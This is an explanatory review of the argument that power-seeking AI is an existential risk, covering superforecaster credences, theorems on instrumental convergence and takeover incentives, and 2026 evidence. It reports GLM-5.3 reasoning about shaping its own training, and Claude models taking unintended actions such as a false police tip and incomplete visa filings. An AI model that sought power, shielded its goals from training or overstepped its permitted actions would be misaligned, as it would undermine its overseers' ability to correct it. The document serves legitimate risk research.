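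Open Philanthropy gave Good Judgment a $231,000 contract for the superforecasters' reviews and some further forecasts about AI. The 21 reviewers, ten of them classed as AI experts, first worked alone in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the reviewers could challenge each other and other superforecasters could join in. A last round of updates followed in May 2023.

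| Premise | Median working alone, 2022 | Median in May 2023 | Tarsney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 67.5% | 80% | 55% |
| Incentives | 85% | 90% | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | 50% | 58% | 50% |
| High-impact failures | 30% | 25% | 40% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% | 50% |
| Catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% | 80% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 1% | 3.5% |

The superforecasters' May 2023 medians imply about a 10% chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, close to Tarsney's 8.8%. They differ from him mainly in what they expect afterwards. They think humanity would almost always keep some power, while he thinks there is a 50% chance it would lose all its power. Like Tarsney, the superforecasters are more optimistic than Carlsmith about high-impact failures and less sure that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, and they go further than Tarsney on both points.

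The forecasters' own numbers are another way to test for the multiple-stage fallacy. For most forecasters, the product of the six credences was close to the overall estimate, but some differed sharply. One gave an overall risk of 5% although the six credences multiplied to about 0.007%, and another gave 15% although the product was 0.4%. A third gave an overall risk of 12%, which was lower than the product of 16%. The group medians are less useful for measuring the bias, because multiplying medians doesn't generally give the median of the individual products. In May 2023 the product of the medians was 0.2%, below the overall median of 1%. When the forecasters worked alone, it was 0.9%, above the overall median of 0.3%.

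The group also gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. If it did, they gave a 6% chance that loss of control over it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Carlsmith noted that 40% for AGI and 80% for APS systems can both be right, since the definitions differ, but wondered whether they differ enough to explain such a gap. Definitions also caused trouble for one forecaster, who answered every question twice, using two meanings of "strategic awareness".

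In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), Carlsmith wrote that the results had lowered his confidence in his own view somewhat, but not a lot. The superforecasters' written arguments hadn't moved him much, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower numbers. He also wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters on questions this distant, where their record is less proven. But he accepted that their lower estimates should make him less worried, since higher ones would have made him more worried. He added that good forecasters might be best at weighing considerations everyone already knows about, and that their written arguments wouldn't necessarily show this skill.

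Carlsmith was least willing to defer to the superforecasters on the catastrophe premise, which he regards as largely a question of ethics. The philosophers agree much more closely on this premise than on the overall risk. The three who answered, Tarsney, Levinstein and Thorstad, gave it probabilities of 80%, 90% and 98%, while the superforecasters gave it 40%.

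## Later theory and observation

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, written in June 2025, Tarsney examined instrumental convergence, the thesis behind Carlsmith's focus on power. He asked how much we can predict about an agent without knowing its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake. His version is more general than earlier theorems on the subject, which assumed a good deal about the agent or its surroundings. One by Alexander Turner and colleagues, for instance, covers agents that collect rewards step by step and care less about later rewards.

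### Power when the goals are unknown

Tarsney treats an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. Each plan the agent could follow gives every outcome a probability, and he calls this set of probabilities a lottery. The agent's power is the range of lotteries it can bring about, from only one if it can't affect anything to all of them if it can guarantee any outcome it likes.

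He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. It gives each outcome a score between 0 and 1, weights the scores by probability, and follows the plan with the highest total. Because we don't know the agent's goals, he treats the scores as random, assuming that no outcome is more likely than another to get a high score, that every range of scores has some chance of coming up, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all the outcomes.

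Tarsney then compares four ways in which position A might give an agent more power than position B.

| Sense of power | A gives more power than B if | Choice of a random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | A more often than B |
| Interiority | A's lotteries extend beyond B's in every direction | A with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | A offers every lottery that B would offer if some outcomes swapped places, and more | A at least as often as B |
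| Permuted interiority | A's lotteries extend in every direction beyond those B would offer after such a swap | A more often than B |

The inclusion result holds because extra lotteries never make an agent worse off. The agent can still do whatever it would have done in B, and some agents will prefer one of the new lotteries. The rest are indifferent between the two positions and choose at random.

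Interiority might describe what happens when an agent gains money, energy or computing power that helps with any goal. In A, the agent can take its favorite lottery from B and move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Since it always gains something, it will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach A. Survival usually fits this pattern, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could normally get the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information can't reduce an agent's power, because the agent can ignore it.

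Tarsney admits that real choices rarely, if ever, fit the first two definitions, because nearly every action closes off something that another would have left open. The permuted versions cover more cases because they depend only on how much control an agent has, not on which particular outcomes it can bring about. But permuted inclusion no longer guarantees that agents will tend to choose power, as one of Tarsney's examples shows. In it, an agent can go up and get a single lottery, or go down and choose between two.

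| Lottery | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, option A | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, option B | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Option A is the upper lottery with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped. Going down therefore offers a copy of what going up offers, plus option B, so it gives the agent more power in the permuted sense. To see what the agent will do, call its scores for the first two outcomes u1 and u2. Outcome 3 has the same probability everywhere and drops out of the comparison:

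Option A minus up = (u2 − u1) / 6

Option B minus up = (u2 − u1) / 3

An agent that prefers outcome 2 goes down and takes option B. For an agent that prefers outcome 1, both differences are negative, so it goes up. The two preferences are equally likely, so a random agent is equally likely to go up or down. Option B doubles the benefit of going down for agents that prefer outcome 2, but they would have gone down without it.

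### Where power predicts little, and where it predicts more

Tarsney proves that no single score for power can both rank every position an agent could be in and predict which position a random agent will tend to choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes and two positions. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving 1/12 for each of the others.

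Some agents are easy to please: they score one outcome 0 and every other outcome 1. Their expected utility is 1 in the first position and 11/12 in the second, so they prefer the first, which protects them from the worst outcome. Other agents are hard to please and want only one outcome. Their expected utility is 1/9 in the first position and 3/12 in the second, so they prefer the second, which gives them a better chance of getting what they want. We can't say which position a random agent will prefer until we know more about where its goals come from.

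Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more predictive when an agent could gain absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an expected-utility maximiser, whatever it wants. Perfect control is almost certainly impossible in practice, but power close to it would be nearly as attractive. In a world of many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and requires an agent to give up other things it values, instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting what the agent will do.

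An agent has reason to seek even near-absolute power only if the attempt is worth the risk. Suppose it expects a utility of 1 if it takes over and 0 if it tries and fails. If cooperating with people would give it 0.9, it should attempt a takeover only when its chance of success is above 90%. If cooperating would give it 0.2, a chance above 20% is enough. These numbers are invented, and Tarsney leaves realistic calculations to future research. Because the decision depends on the chance of success, the reviewers' disagreement about rivals and defences matters even for predicting what AI systems would try to do. Fewer systems would have a reason to attempt a takeover if Aschenbrenner is right that competitors would keep a dangerous system in check, and more would if Soares is right that AI might quickly become far more capable than its opponents.

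The paper defends only one premise of the wider argument. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he says it is unclear whether alignment will be hard, which fits the 50% he gave alignment difficulty in 2021. He also doesn't show that an agent seeking power for itself would take it from others. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza and nobody loses any. He expects, but doesn't prove, that power is at least partly zero-sum when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

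### From useful power to a takeover

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), had reached a more sceptical conclusion. Gallow also gives an imaginary superintelligence random desires, and finds that in a one-off choice between two options it is equally likely to prefer either. In larger or longer decisions, it tends to favour options that leave less to chance, options that preserve its current desires, and options that lead to more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or power.

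The results differ partly because the two philosophers describe outcomes differently. In most of Gallow's cases, an agent can care about how it got something as well as what it got, so winning a prize and stealing it are different outcomes. Two actions then never lead to the same outcome, so one can never offer every lottery the other offers, and Tarsney's inclusion and interiority results don't apply. Gallow's description seems more realistic for an agent whose desires are completely unknown. Tarsney answers that if we know nothing about an agent, a dislike of seeking power is no more likely than a liking for it, so the agent might still choose power more often than not, though he doesn't prove that it would.

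Gallow's bias towards later choices sounds similar to a desire for power, but the two can favour different actions. Suppose an agent can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for another. If there are ten prizes and each is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a 90% chance that it will wait. Now suppose it can stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. The same bias makes it more likely to play. Removing humans could also leave an agent with fewer decisions to make, since humans tend to create them.

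Another difficulty is that power may be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow notes that a billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to spend his life trying to get it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three easily confused claims: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. Each claim is harder to establish than the one before, and the argument for catastrophe needs the last. Thorstad's earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, had already distinguished what helps an agent from what it will do.

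Thorstad gives the example of bank robbery. He could use the money, but he also cares about other people and the law, so it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank, even if he could get away with it. An AI system might likewise have some goals that power would serve and others that rule out taking it. To expect a takeover, we need some reason to think that the system's concern for people would be missing or far too weak.

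Thorstad doubts that training errors are large enough to provide one. Many of the standard examples involve very simple systems, such as an agent that was trained to open chests with keys but began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Language models understand instructions much better. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That is decent evidence that such models can recognise a terrible plan, but weaker evidence about how a more capable system would act when it had real power to gain. Thorstad's critics worry about this gap between understanding and behaviour.

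Thorstad's objection to Turner's theorem is stronger. The theorem treats shutdown as a dead end, which most random goals give an agent reason to avoid. Thorstad replaces the dead end with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where an agent could do things like count sheep but which it could never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most agents would go there. Developers could then make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. If a clever agent would turn down Dreamland because it sees that counting one sheep is much like counting another, then the number of available states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

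The same problem affects Tarsney's permuted results, which also treat outcomes as interchangeable. His inclusion and interiority results avoid it because they never rely on swapping one outcome for another, but they apply to the fewest real choices.

Carlsmith has since acknowledged that the discussion of instrumental convergence is among the weakest parts of his report. Even if misbehaving systems would seek power in some situations, as the report claims and Garfinkel doubted, they may never encounter those situations. He now thinks that showing a system would seek power in practice requires looking at its goals, abilities and circumstances together. He points out that few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars.

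Carlsmith's current view is close to Tarsney's. He thinks something like the original argument works when AI systems could take over easily and in many ways. For weaker systems, he sees a list of problems that become more worrying as takeover gets easier, but no clean argument. This claim is narrower and more defensible than the one Tarsney reviewed. It also makes evidence about how fast AI is advancing and how well people control it more important than any general theorem about power.

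### Evidence from 2026

Tarsney's 55% for timelines now looks too low. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development substantially. They mean roughly the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

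Their forecast relies heavily on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR thinks Anthropic is advancing AI at about twice the historical rate, though it wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. It guesses that AI itself is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues wrote their update quickly and say it may contain modelling errors, but they doubt these would change the main conclusions.

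There are other reasons not to rely on the exact year. The authors include Lifland and Kokotajlo, who gave two of the three highest overall estimates in their reviews of Carlsmith's report, so this isn't a new outside opinion. Their dates also change a lot. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for one milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 after only three months. The milestone was the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

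But the deadline in Carlsmith's premise is 2070. The forecast could be wrong by decades and 55% would still look low, provided the systems that arrive can also plan and understand what they could gain from power. If Tarsney had assigned 100% to the timelines premise and kept his other credences the same, his total would have been 6.4%. An earlier arrival might change those credences too, because it would leave more years before 2070 for something to go wrong and less time to prepare. The forecast doesn't address whether AI systems would seek power once they existed.

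A finding about the language model GLM-5.3 bears more directly on what such systems might want. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that the model occasionally reasoned about its own training, considering that developers might train future models on its answers and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. They noticed this while reading transcripts of standard tests for the safety organisation Apollo Research. The tests hadn't mentioned training or future models, and the researchers hadn't tried to produce this reasoning.

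A scheming system of the kind Carlsmith worries about would have to reason this way to protect its goals from training. In these transcripts, though, the model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. The same reasoning could protect bad goals, but Højmark and Newman don't report a case in which it did. The transcripts came from tests of a finished model, so they can't show whether the reasoning changed the outcome of its training. The researchers want developers to look for this reasoning during training.

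It is also unclear how far the finding supports the theory. In Gallow's account, agents are biased towards keeping their desires because they compare possible futures by what they want now. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals at all. The GLM-5.3 finding doesn't settle that dispute. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the model's reasoning grew out of habits it learned while being rewarded in training, such as thinking about how its work would be graded. If so, the model may have learned to think about training without having any general drive to protect its goals.

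Tarsney's optimism about high-impact failures depends partly on people correcting smaller ones. *The Wire* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's digest of press reports, describes a modest example from October 2026. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions during tests and internal use. Claude gave Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide and submitted incomplete visa applications through a State Department website. In response, Anthropic said it was cutting its internal tests off from the live internet.

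Here a developer noticed a limited failure, made it public and changed its practice, as we might hope given Tarsney's 40% for high-impact failures. The change limits what Claude can reach during a test, but it doesn't by itself make Claude less likely to do the same thing when given internet access for ordinary work. The false tip and the visa forms were also fairly easy to recognise as mistakes, and neither was clearly an attempt to gain power. A system trying to avoid correction would be a harder test.

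No publicly known AI failure has caused anywhere near $1 trillion in damage, and a single disaster of that size would be hard to miss. Smaller losses could add up less visibly, but they count towards Carlsmith's threshold only if they come from unintended power-seeking. The absence of such damage so far is mildly reassuring, but it is only weak evidence about the period up to 2070, because for most of that time AI systems would be far more capable than those used until now.
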